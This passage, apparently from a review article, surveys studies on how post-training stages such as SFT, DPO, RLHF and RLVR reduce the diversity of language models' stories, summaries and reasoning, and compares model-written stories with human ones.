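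The final model's continuations were also much more alike across sources than the human endings. The range in emotional content across the three sources shrank from 17.8 percentage points to 3.3, and the largest stylistic difference between any two sources, measured by MMD², fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The tuned model wrote in almost the same style whatever story it was continuing, despite instructions to maintain the author's tone and voice. This is strong evidence of low stylistic diversity across prompts, but it doesn't show that the plots converged too.

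Li and colleagues checked three other families by comparing only the base and final tuned versions. Emotional content in *New Yorker* continuations fell in all of them:

| Surprise, curiosity or conflict, % | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55.1 | 32.8 |

The tuned versions of these models end much closer to the human level of 41 per cent than Olmo does, at 21 per cent. Tuning appears to remove strong emotion in general, but falling so far below the human level may be particular to Olmo's training. Thematic steps also became more even in every family, while the results for style were less consistent. The researchers did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat, and they make no claim about the quality of the stories.

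### Writing prompts and the older OLMo models

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different conclusion about the stages. They selected 53 Reddit writing prompts that each had at least 50 human stories. Every model wrote 50 stories per prompt, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. To keep the base models writing stories, the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a different human story each time, so some of the measured diversity comes from the openings.

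Researchers compared five pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. In all five pairs, the tuned version was less diverse in both meaning and wording. This was true whether the tuned models received the same plain-text prompts as the base models or prompts in their own chat template, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the whole gap. The chat template usually lowered diversity further.

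Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the intermediate checkpoints of OLMo and OLMo 2, both with 7 billion parameters. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, and RLVR had little effect. They name DPO as the main cause, based mostly on two measures that compare generated stories with human ones.

To calculate *recall*, the researchers represent each story as a point, using its embedding, and draw a sphere around each generated story with a radius equal to the distance to its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of human stories that lie inside at least one sphere. MAUVE compares the overall distribution of generated stories with that of human ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues note that a low MAUVE score can come from poor quality as well as low diversity.

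Both measures need large samples, so the researchers pooled the stories from all 53 prompts, and the results therefore don't measure per-prompt diversity. Recall can also fall when a model's stories become less like human writing without becoming more alike. Suppose that DPO gave every story the same polished style but left the plots as varied as before. If the embeddings reflected the change in style, fewer human stories would lie inside the spheres, and recall would drop.

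Karouzos and colleagues also tried to restore diversity during text generation. At each step, their method restricts the choice to tokens with high probability under the tuned model, then weights them by the geometric mean of their probabilities under the base and tuned models. This modestly increased per-prompt diversity in four of the five model families, all except Llama 3.1, with no loss on their measure of quality. They conclude that changes at generation time alone cannot solve the problem, but the method recovers some of the diversity without retraining if the base model can be run alongside the tuned one.

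### Why the studies disagree about the stages

| | Models | What the measure compares | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Meaning of stories from one prompt | SFT |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Themes and emotions within a story | Usually SFT |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Style of continuations from one opening | DPO |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | OLMo and OLMo 2, 7 billion | Coverage of human stories, all prompts pooled | DPO |

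One possible explanation is that SFT narrows the range of plots in the stories, while DPO mainly narrows the range of styles. The results for Olmo 3 fit this explanation fairly well, and a change in style could also contribute to the fall in recall that Peeperkorn and colleagues found. But no study has measured plot and style separately on the same stories from all the checkpoints, and DPO did reduce differences in meaning on several of Karouzos and colleagues' tasks.

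Training data are another likely cause, because Peeperkorn and colleagues tested older models with different SFT and preference data. If their SFT examples were more varied than Olmo 3's, SFT would have left more diversity for DPO to remove. The size of the DPO effect can vary this way even within one family, as it does between the Think and Instruct lines. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because Karouzos and Peeperkorn both used 7-billion-parameter models and still disagreed.

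How a study prompts and samples from the base model also affects how large the drop at SFT appears. Part of that drop may occur because SFT removes base-model output that is not a story at all. Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied story openings, which prevent much of this output and would make SFT look less harmful in their study. Temperature could also affect the apparent drop. Li and colleagues used 1.2, at which a base model produces more disordered text, so the drop looks larger. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which should make the drop smaller, yet they still found that SFT had the largest effect on stories.

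The results agree much better on the last stage, RLVR. In the models that had already gone through SFT and DPO, it changed the diversity of stories only slightly on every measure used.

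## Experiments that train models with different tuning methods

Researchers who tune models themselves can separate the effect of a tuning method from the effect of its data, which they cannot do with published checkpoints. They can start every run from one base model, keep the data fixed and change only the method. If the resulting models differ by more than chance would explain, the method is the likely cause, at least for that base model and dataset.

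The comparison is still not perfectly even, because an RLHF or DPO model has usually gone through SFT first and so has had more training than the SFT model, as well as a different kind. A fairer control would be an SFT model trained further on the preferred answers, but the two summarisation experiments described here don't include one. They also tune models of at most 8 billion parameters for one task at a time. Commercial developers tune much larger models on many tasks at once, so the size of an effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in a commercial assistant.

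### SFT and RLHF on Reddit summaries

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They then trained the SFT model against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. They repeated the experiment with five base models from the older OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

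Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.0. Kirk and colleagues measured per-prompt diversity among the 16 summaries of each post, and across-prompt diversity using one summary of each post. In LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt EAD and embedding distance but did not meaningfully change the NLI score.

The table shows the results for the largest OPT model, averaged over three versions trained on different parts of the Reddit data. The NLI scores use a different scale from the formula given earlier and can fall below zero, but a higher score still means more diversity. In best-of-64 sampling, the SFT model generates 64 summaries and the reward model picks one.

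| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Per prompt** | | | |
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | not reported |
| **Across prompts** | | | |
| EAD | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 1/16, or 0.06. With a score of 0.07, the RLHF model must have written almost the same summary of a post nearly every time. The results were less extreme for the four smaller OPT models, whose embedding distances fell from 0.45–0.50 after SFT to 0.12–0.15 after RLHF.

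Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made LLaMA's answers to different prompts slightly more alike, and they believe this is the first rigorous demonstration of that effect. The OPT results support this finding only in part. RLHF reduced the embedding distance between summaries of different posts by 0.10 in the smallest OPT model, by 0.02 to 0.05 in the next three, and not at all in the largest, even though the largest model had settled on one summary for each post.

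### The reward model and the penalty

RLHF could narrow a model's output because the reward model gives higher scores to one kind of answer, or because of how reinforcement learning optimises the reward. Kirk and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling to separate these explanations, since it uses the same reward model without further training. With LLaMA and *n* = 16, the chosen summaries of different posts were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. They conclude that the reward model cannot be the only cause of the loss of diversity across prompts. In OPT, however, best-of-64 sampling slightly reduced across-prompt embedding distance at every model size.

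Best-of-*n* also applies a reward model much more weakly than RLHF does. Best-of-16 can multiply the probability of an answer by 16 at most. Kirk and colleagues trained with the RLHF penalty β at 0.05. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, if one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. A reward model with narrow preferences could therefore reduce diversity only a little in best-of-16 and a great deal in RLHF. The paper doesn't report per-prompt results for best-of-*n*, which would have been more informative because RLHF had its largest effect on per-prompt diversity.

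Under the exact solution, a stronger penalty would also keep the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve its diversity. At β = 1, the same difference in score would change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of only 1.65. But when Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, stronger penalties led to less per-prompt diversity and generally to worse summaries. They don't explain this result, but it suggests that training at the higher settings ended far from the exact solution. If so, some of the lost diversity may come from how PPO behaves in practice rather than from the RLHF objective.

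### No clear difference on general instructions

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used SFT and RLHF models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained from LLaMA. In initial tests, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between the two, so they reported full diversity results only for summarisation. The abstract introduces both tasks before stating that RLHF significantly reduces diversity, which can make the finding seem broader than it is.

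Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work best on short texts, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which could distort the scores. Another possible reason is that a single OpenAI model wrote all the example answers in AlpacaFarm's SFT data, so SFT may have removed much of the variety before RLHF began. The researchers can't test this because they didn't measure the diversity of any base model.

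The study shows that RLHF can remove most of the diversity that remains after SFT on one task. It did not include the base model, so it does not measure how much SFT had already removed or which stage reduced diversity more. Later work on Olmo 3 included the base model and found that SFT usually caused the larger loss. Liu's comparisons on open questions showed no consistent effect of the stages after SFT.

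### Creative tasks and reasoning

Summaries are a poor substitute for stories in this kind of experiment because the post being summarised determines most of what a summary should contain. A good summariser may well give similar answers every time. A story premise leaves the writer much more freedom, so a loss of variety in stories is harder to defend as an improvement.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions to measure how each step of fine-tuning changes diversity. They distinguish the diversity of a model's token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes a sentence with 20 open positions and chooses evenly between two synonyms at each. It has one bit of entropy at every open position and can produce over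 a million different sentences, but they all mean the same thing.

O'Mahony and colleagues compared their own models with some open-weight ones and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity differently. Karouzos and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the collapse on creative tasks to the reward step. That agrees with Kirk and colleagues' result for summaries, but not with the result for Olmo 3, whose stories lost most of their diversity at SFT. Both findings could hold if the SFT data differed in variety, but comparing separate studies cannot confirm this.

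SFT can narrow a model's output without any preference data. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* evaluates models tuned on reasoning tasks by their Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. During SFT, Pass@1 improved while Pass@*k* for larger *k* fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set, so its Pass@1 is 50 per cent and its Pass@10 is 99.9 per cent. After SFT, it always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. Its Pass@1 rises to 60 per cent, but its Pass@10 falls to 60 per cent because repeated attempts no longer differ. The paper attributes the drop to this kind of convergence on one line of reasoning and one final answer. The loss is easier to judge than in creative writing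 because repeating a wrong answer has no value.

### Five preference methods on the same base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared more methods and changed the SFT data. For their diversity tests, they tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on the same collection of Reddit posts and human comparisons that Kirk and colleagues had used. Each tuned model then wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1.0.

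They tried PPO and DPO along with three other methods:

- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them. Each answer's learning signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- **KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) uses separate answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
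- **ORPO** (odds-ratio preference optimization) imitates the better answer in each pair, as SFT would, and adds a term that raises its odds relative to the worse one.

PPO and GRPO are *online* methods, which learn from answers the model writes during training. DPO, KTO and ORPO are *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed collection of answers.

Karouzos and colleagues ran SFT on Reddit summaries, news summaries or a mixture of the two. In all three cases, the preference data came from Reddit. The table gives the embedding distance between summaries of the same news article. The percentages come from a separate test at a temperature of 0.7 and show how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

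| Preference method | SFT on Reddit | SFT on both | SFT on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 (36.1%) | 0.31 (57.3%) | 0.30 (54.9%) |
| PPO | 0.21 (59.7%) | 0.25 (58.1%) | 0.31 (60.1%) |
| DPO | 0.24 (58.1%) | 0.21 (68.5%) | 0.30 (56.8%) |
| ORPO | 0.32 (35.3%) | 0.31 (57.0%) | 0.30 (57.1%) |
| GRPO | 0.35 (58.8%) | 0.30 (60.7%) | 0.31 (63.1%) |
| KTO | 0.41 (51.1%) | 0.31 (55.4%) | 0.30 (56.4%) |

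After SFT on Reddit, every preference method reduced diversity. PPO cut the distance by more than half. This loss is much smaller than in OPT, but it confirms, on a newer model, the direction of Kirk and colleagues' result. PPO barely changed the NLI score, as in LLaMA. Only DPO lowered that score much, from 1.08 to 0.95.

The choice of method clearly matters in this column. PPO, GRPO and DPO raised the win rate on news to almost the same level, but the distance was 0.35 with GRPO, 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO. PPO and GRPO used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so their results are fairly comparable. KTO's learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's, so KTO may have preserved more diversity partly because it changed the model less.

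### How the SFT data changes the effect of the method

After SFT on news, the methods barely differ, with every distance at 0.30 or 0.31, so a ranking of methods from one SFT model may not apply to another. Changing the SFT data from Reddit to news lowered the distance by 0.16 before any preference tuning. That is more than GRPO, ORPO or KTO lowered it after SFT on Reddit, but less than PPO or DPO did.

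The tuning method can still matter when SFT includes data from the target task. With the mixed SFT data, DPO reduced the distance from 0.31 to 0.21 and PPO reduced it to 0.25, while the other three methods had almost no effect. The SFT model's distance was nearly the same with mixed data as with news alone, so its initial diversity cannot explain why DPO reduced the distance with mixed data but not with news alone.

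A simpler explanation is that DPO barely changed the model trained on news, as the win rates suggest. DPO raised the win rate on Reddit posts from 59.6 to 89.9 per cent after SFT on Reddit, but only from 66.2 to 67.8 per cent after SFT on news, with the same preference data. None of DPO, KTO and ORPO improved the news-trained model's news summaries by much more than two percentage points. When tuning has so little effect on quality, the lack of an effect on diversity is not strong evidence that the method is harmless.

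GRPO provides better evidence that preference tuning with a reward model can raise the win rate without reducing semantic diversity. After SFT on news, GRPO raised the win rate on news by about eight points and left the embedding distance essentially unchanged. PPO raised the win rate by about five points, also with essentially no change in embedding distance. Both results come from one base model and one task.

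Some of the variety behind the high starting value of 0.46 may have come from poor summaries that preference tuning then removed. The model with SFT on Reddit alone beat the reference summary on only 36 per cent of news articles. That explanation doesn't fit ORPO, however, which lowered the distance to 0.32 without improving the win rate.

### Imitating one model or several

Karouzos and colleagues also tried *pseudo-labelling*, in which a larger model supplies the training examples. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model wrote three summaries of each news article. SFT trained the smaller models to imitate these summaries, and preference tuning trained them to favour these summaries over the original human-written one.

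| After pseudo-labelling | SFT | PPO | DPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| EAD | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

SFT alone reduced the embedding distance to 0.07, the study's clearest case of imitation, rather than a preference method, causing the collapse in diversity. Its win rate on news rose to 83.4 per cent, higher than in any run without pseudo-labelling. The judge compared one summary at a time with a reference, so it could not penalise repetition across summaries.

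The summaries of different articles also became more alike. The DPO version's summaries tended to begin with "The article discusses" and then report what the author argued or recommended, whether the subject was food, a Greek island or football. An exact search found this pattern in about 10 per cent of its summaries, close to the larger model's 10.5 per cent. The pattern appeared in about 0.2 per cent of human summaries and of summaries by models trained on the Reddit data.

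SFT had reduced the embedding distance to 0.07 before PPO and GRPO began, and both ended with roughly three times that distance, so they must have increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues instead describe them as preserving it. They suggest that exploration during training, together with the penalty for straying from the reference model, kept the model from settling on the larger model's templates. If the reference was the SFT model, as is usual, the penalty would have worked against the increase. GRPO's win rate was 80.2 per cent, only slightly below SFT's, so it is unlikely that the extra variety was mostly bad summaries.

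These runs used a single model as the source of examples, so they don't show whether synthetic data has to reduce diversity this much. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the number of sources instead of the tuning method and found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can preserve more variety in the model's text. The result supports the explanation Karouzos and colleagues later gave for the difference between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines.

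## Stories by tuned models compared with stories by people

Some researchers give tuned models premises that human authors have also used, then compare the two sets of stories. Most of these studies test widely used commercial assistants, and none of the main studies includes a base model.

### Judging stories in threes

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories in triplets. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written from the same prompt, and decides which candidate is closer to the reference. The judge considers the themes, the course of events and the outcome, and ignores style, names and length. Thennal D K and Hatzel chose this task because it is easier and less subjective than rating a story's creativity.

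The prompts and human stories came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The researchers kept 44 prompts with two human stories each. Every story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. Each pair was posted within 15 minutes, so neither writer was likely to have borrowed from the other.

Ten tuned models then wrote two stories per prompt. Four were leading models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three were open models with around 30 billion parameters, and three were the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The researchers left out the Olmo 3 base model because in early tests it did not write coherent stories and kept missing the word limit.

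Two annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets. They agreed on 86 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their choices already favoured the models' stories:

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Annotators chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model and a person | 7 | The model, 100% |
| A model | A different model and a person | 28 | The model, 91.1% |
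| A person | A different person and a model | 11 | The model, 72.7% |

A hundred triplets are too few to compare individual models, so Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the judging. In their largest test, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and the method chose the candidate whose summary had the closer embedding. Its choices matched the annotators' 82 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-5 to choose directly did about as well, at 81 per cent.

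### Self-similarity of models and people

*Self-similarity* is how often a story is closer to a second story from the same source than to a story from another source. A score of 50 per cent means that a source's stories are no closer to one another than to stories from other sources. For human stories, the second story is by a different person who answered the same prompt.

| Source | Self-similarity |
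|---|---|
| Most of the seven larger models | 80–90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.9% |
| Olmo 3, SFT checkpoint | 62.6% |
| People | 30.8% |

When the reference came from a model and one candidate from a person, the person's story was the closer match only 9 to 17 per cent of the time. The self-similarity score of 30.8 per cent for people's stories is better evidence of a difference in variety, although it comes from only 44 pairs. If models and people wrote different kinds of story but with equal variety, the first result could still occur, but people's stories would be closer to one another than to the models' stories, and their self-similarity would be above 50 per cent.

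The pattern was weaker but still present when each story in a triplet came from a different prompt, which suggests that the models' stories are also less diverse across prompts.

### Close to the average human story

A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, and geometry offers a possible explanation. If the human stories for one prompt are points scattered around an average point, at an average squared distance of v from it, then the squared distance between two randomly chosen human stories averages 2v. If a model always wrote the average story, its squared distance from a human story would average only v. The model's story would therefore usually be closer to a person's story than a second person's would be, even though the model's stories had no variety.

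Thennal D K and Hatzel draw a similar conclusion about the leading models, which they say converge on a generic "mean" narrative. They compared three groups of models separately, with GPT-5 as the judge, and kept only the choices in which it reported full confidence. People's self-similarity varied greatly with the competition:

| Models competing with the human stories | Self-similarity of people |
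|---|---|
| Four leading models | 6.8% |
| Open models of around 30 billion parameters | 21.6% |
| Three Olmo 3 checkpoints, 7 billion parameters | 50.0% |

The leading models' stories nearly always beat the second human story, which fits the idea that they lie near the human average. The small Olmo models' stories won only half the time, but they aren't necessarily more varied, because a model can also lose by writing stories unlike anyone's. Suppose human stories have an expected squared distance v from their average, so that two human stories are expected to be 2v apart in squared distance. If a model's stories all lie at a distance d from the human average, their expected squared distance from a human story is v + d², which also equals 2v when d² = v. People's self-similarity therefore depends on both how varied the model's stories are and how closely they resemble human ones.

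The researchers attribute the trend across the groups to larger scale and more post-training. But the groups also differ in developer and training data, and even the smallest models had some post-training, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

The Olmo checkpoints are a better test of the training stages. The SFT checkpoint had a self-similarity of 66.7 per cent. The DPO and RLVR checkpoints scored higher, and the stories from one closely resembled the stories from the other. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that the same line of models lost further variety when DPO followed SFT. The Olmo comparison does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

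### Attempts to make the models differ

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to make the models' stories more varied, using a small model trained on GPT-5's choices as the judge. The judge agreed with the annotators 77 per cent of the time.

With top-p at 0.9, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the self-similarity of the Olmo SFT checkpoint from 99.2 to 76.9 per cent. The self-similarity of the DPO and RLVR checkpoints barely changed. Varying top-p between 0.85 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on any of the three checkpoints.

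In the other test, the models in each group took turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to the human ones.

Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that this prompting does little for diversity, but triplets are poorly suited to showing an improvement because they record which candidate is closer, not how close it is. If every distance between the models' stories doubled but the human stories remained further away, the judge would make the same choices.

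Letting the models reason before writing made little difference to self-similarity, which rose by about six points in Qwen3 and fell by about four in Olmo 3.1.

### Plot elements that recur

To identify what a model's stories have in common, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, looked for individual plot elements that the model repeats. In one example, they gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

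Xu and colleagues' *Sui Generis* score measures how rarely such elements recur. They calculate it as follows:

1. Cut the story into segments of equal length, for instance 50 words.
2. Give a model only the first segment and have it continue the story 20 times. Repeat this with the first two segments, the first three and so on.
3. For each segment i, have GPT-4 check whether a similar event occurs in each continuation that began before it. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of the 20 continuations from the first j segments that contain one.
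4. Average the negative logarithms of these shares, giving more weight to continuations from shorter openings:

SGᵢ = −[ Σⱼ 0.9ʲ ln pᵢⱼ ] / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ, summed over j = 1 to i − 1

Suppose the fourth segment of a story reveals that the lighthouse keeper is a ghost. The model writes 20 continuations from each earlier point, and this twist appears in 2 from the first segment, 5 from the first two segments and 10 from the first three. These shares of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 give a score of 1.52. A higher score means the model produces the event less often.

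Xu and colleagues applied the score to 50 Reddit stories, 50 summaries of television episodes, and stories that tuned versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same premises. The human segments scored significantly higher than the models' segments for both sources. Llama 3's stories scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations as when Llama 3 did. These scores differed by 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, while the human and Llama 3 scores differed by more than 6 points. The two models therefore tend to repeat many of the same plot elements.

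Comparisons with human ratings give some support to the automated judgments. GPT-4's judgments of whether two plot segments matched correlated at 0.85 with the average of four people's judgments, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity, though this test used only 20 pairs. In a separate test on nine stories by Llama 3, the scores correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of surprise.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An event that never recurs has a share of 0, whose negative logarithm is infinite, so the score needs a substitute value. The highest scores in a published example are 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so Xu and colleagues appear to substitute one in a million for 0. An event that recurs in 1 of 20 continuations scores 3.00. A single match therefore lowers the score by almost 11 points, so the averages mostly reflect how often an event had no match.

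The score also doesn't compare one person's story with another's, although it does compare a model's story with further attempts by the same model or a similar one. A person who always wrote the same strange plot would still score highly if GPT-4 never came up with it. The results therefore show that the models repeat themselves and seldom anticipate human plots, but not how much people's plots vary.

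### Narrative choices in longer stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer stories, averaging about 5,000 words. A language model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash also answered 304 questions about every story, including its own. The questions covered, for example, whether the narrator comments on the theme and how often the plot jumps in time.

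A classifier that used only the 257 features unrelated to style distinguished human from machine-written stories with an F1 score of 93.2 per cent. (F1 combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found.) Some of the largest differences were:

| Share of stories | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
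| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Two groups of stories can differ on average but be equally diverse. If a share p of stories have some feature, two stories picked at random differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). For conveying emotion through the body, this probability is 47 per cent for people's stories and 31 per cent for the models', so the models' stories are more uniform in this respect. For morally ambivalent protagonists, it is 48 per cent for people and 47 per cent for the models, so the models' stories vary almost as much, although they favour a different kind of protagonist.

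Russell and colleagues also measured variety across all the features together by representing each story as a list of numbers. The average distance from a story to the centre of its group was 33.2 for people and 27.4 for the models. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so these distances measure diversity across prompts.

Two features of the design could enlarge the gap. The researchers chose their questions by looking for ways the sources differed, so the questions are not a neutral sample of the ways stories can vary. The human authors also never saw the prompts. Their stories contain choices that the inferred prompts omit, while all the models started from the same short description.

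For this second reason, Sedaghat Payam (2026) left out the human stories when he re-analysed the collection in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*. He asked how much of the resemblance between different models' stories depends on a shared prompt. On 213 of the narrative features, stories by two models from the same prompt were 41 per cent closer than stories from different prompts on similar subjects. The figure fell to 25 per cent when he kept only cases where a very similar second prompt existed.

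Sedaghat Payam describes this as convergence between models, but two people given the same prompt would presumably also write more similar stories than two people given different prompts. Without pairs of human stories for comparison, the figure cannot show that models converge more than people do.

### Lighthouses and the missing base model

Simple word counts show some of the repetition in tuned models' stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four tuned models using requests as plain as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories, and a lighthouse appeared in more than half. "Elias" occurred about 2,400 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary books.

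Published books are an imperfect comparison because their authors were not all answering the same request. But the contrast is too large for that to fully explain it, and amateur stories on Reddit used the 11 words about as rarely as the books did.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. The words were rare in its pretraining data. In the stories used for post-training, they were more common at the later stages:

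| Stage | Stories in the training data | Stories with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These shares are far too low for the model to be just copying the mix of stories it was trained on. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving a small set of safe stories, but they did not test this. Giving the same requests to the base model and each checkpoint would show when lighthouses first become common.

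The other comparisons with people have the same limitation, because a base model may already be less varied than people. In Li and colleagues' workshop stories, for instance, those by the Olmo 3 base model had three-quarters of the stylistic variance of those by people.

### Many authors against one model

The human stories also come from many authors, so their variance includes both the variation within each person's stories and the differences between people. These studies compare the variance of one model's stories with that total. A lower variance for the model therefore doesn't show that it varies less than a single person does. For example, if the variance were 2 within each person's stories, 5 between people and 3 for the model, the model's stories would vary less than the group's, at 7, but more than any one person's.

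Asking each person to write several stories from the same prompt would provide an estimate of w, but none of these studies did so. In Murthy and colleagues' colour test, one person's two choices were usually closer together than different people's choices, which suggests that b is not zero.

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, gave GPT-5 many authors to imitate. The model first wrote 233 short biographies of imaginary novelists, each based on a real author nominated for a literary prize. It then wrote 1,400 opening chapters, working each time from a randomly chosen biography and detailed instructions to plan an original literary novel. Wilkens compared the texts by the average cosine similarity of their embeddings, where a lower value means more variety.

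| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 chapters from the same biography | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 chapters from a one-line request | 0.682 |
| 258 prize-nominated human novels | 0.635 |
| GPT-5 chapters from randomly chosen biographies | 0.580 |

GPT-5's chapters were more alike than the human novels when it was given a one-line request, but less alike when it was given different biographies. The prompts with biographies also had more elaborate instructions, but chapters that shared a biography had a similarity of 0.71 under the same kind of instructions, so the different biographies probably account for much of the added variety. Wilkens could not calculate a comparable figure for novels by the same person because few of the human authors had more than one nominated novel.

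This comparison doesn't establish that GPT-5 can be more varied than prize-nominated novelists. The human embeddings are averages over whole books, while the model's represent single chapters. Averaging smooths out differences between passages, which can make the books look more alike. Wilkens checked that a book's opening resembles the whole book, but did not report how similar the openings are to one another. Some of the model's variety also comes from the biographies, which drew on the lives and work of real people.

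*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of variation in a brainstorming task by comparing only the first idea from each participant, so repetition by one participant does not affect the result. People's first ideas were more diverse than those of a model with no persona, which fits the view that such a model behaves like one author answering many times.

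Another approach is to treat each model as a separate author. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did this with standard creativity tests and found that answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people. Thennal D K and Hatzel's annotators likewise found stories by two different models more similar to each other than to a person's story in 91 per cent of their judgments. These comparisons are fairer than comparing one model with many people, but models are still less independent than human authors because developers train them on overlapping web text and sometimes on other models' answers.

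## Repetition in large collections of generated poems and jokes

Poems and jokes are short, so researchers can collect far more of them than stories. A large enough collection shows which words, rhymes and punchlines a model uses constantly and which it almost never uses. But nearly all of these collections come only from tuned models, so they show that tuned models repeat themselves, not that tuning caused the repetition. Direct comparisons of base and tuned models on poems appear to be rare. West and Potts's poetry contest and a study of rhyme both compare them, but neither measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

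### More than a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, which gave 3,720 combinations. For each combination, 19 models each wrote a request for a poem, and each of the 16 models answered every request once.

This design keeps the results from depending on the wording of a single prompt, but it also adds some variety. Llama 3.1's requests averaged 10 words, for example, while the Ministral models' requests averaged more than 60. A model given the same request 19 times would probably have written more similar poems.

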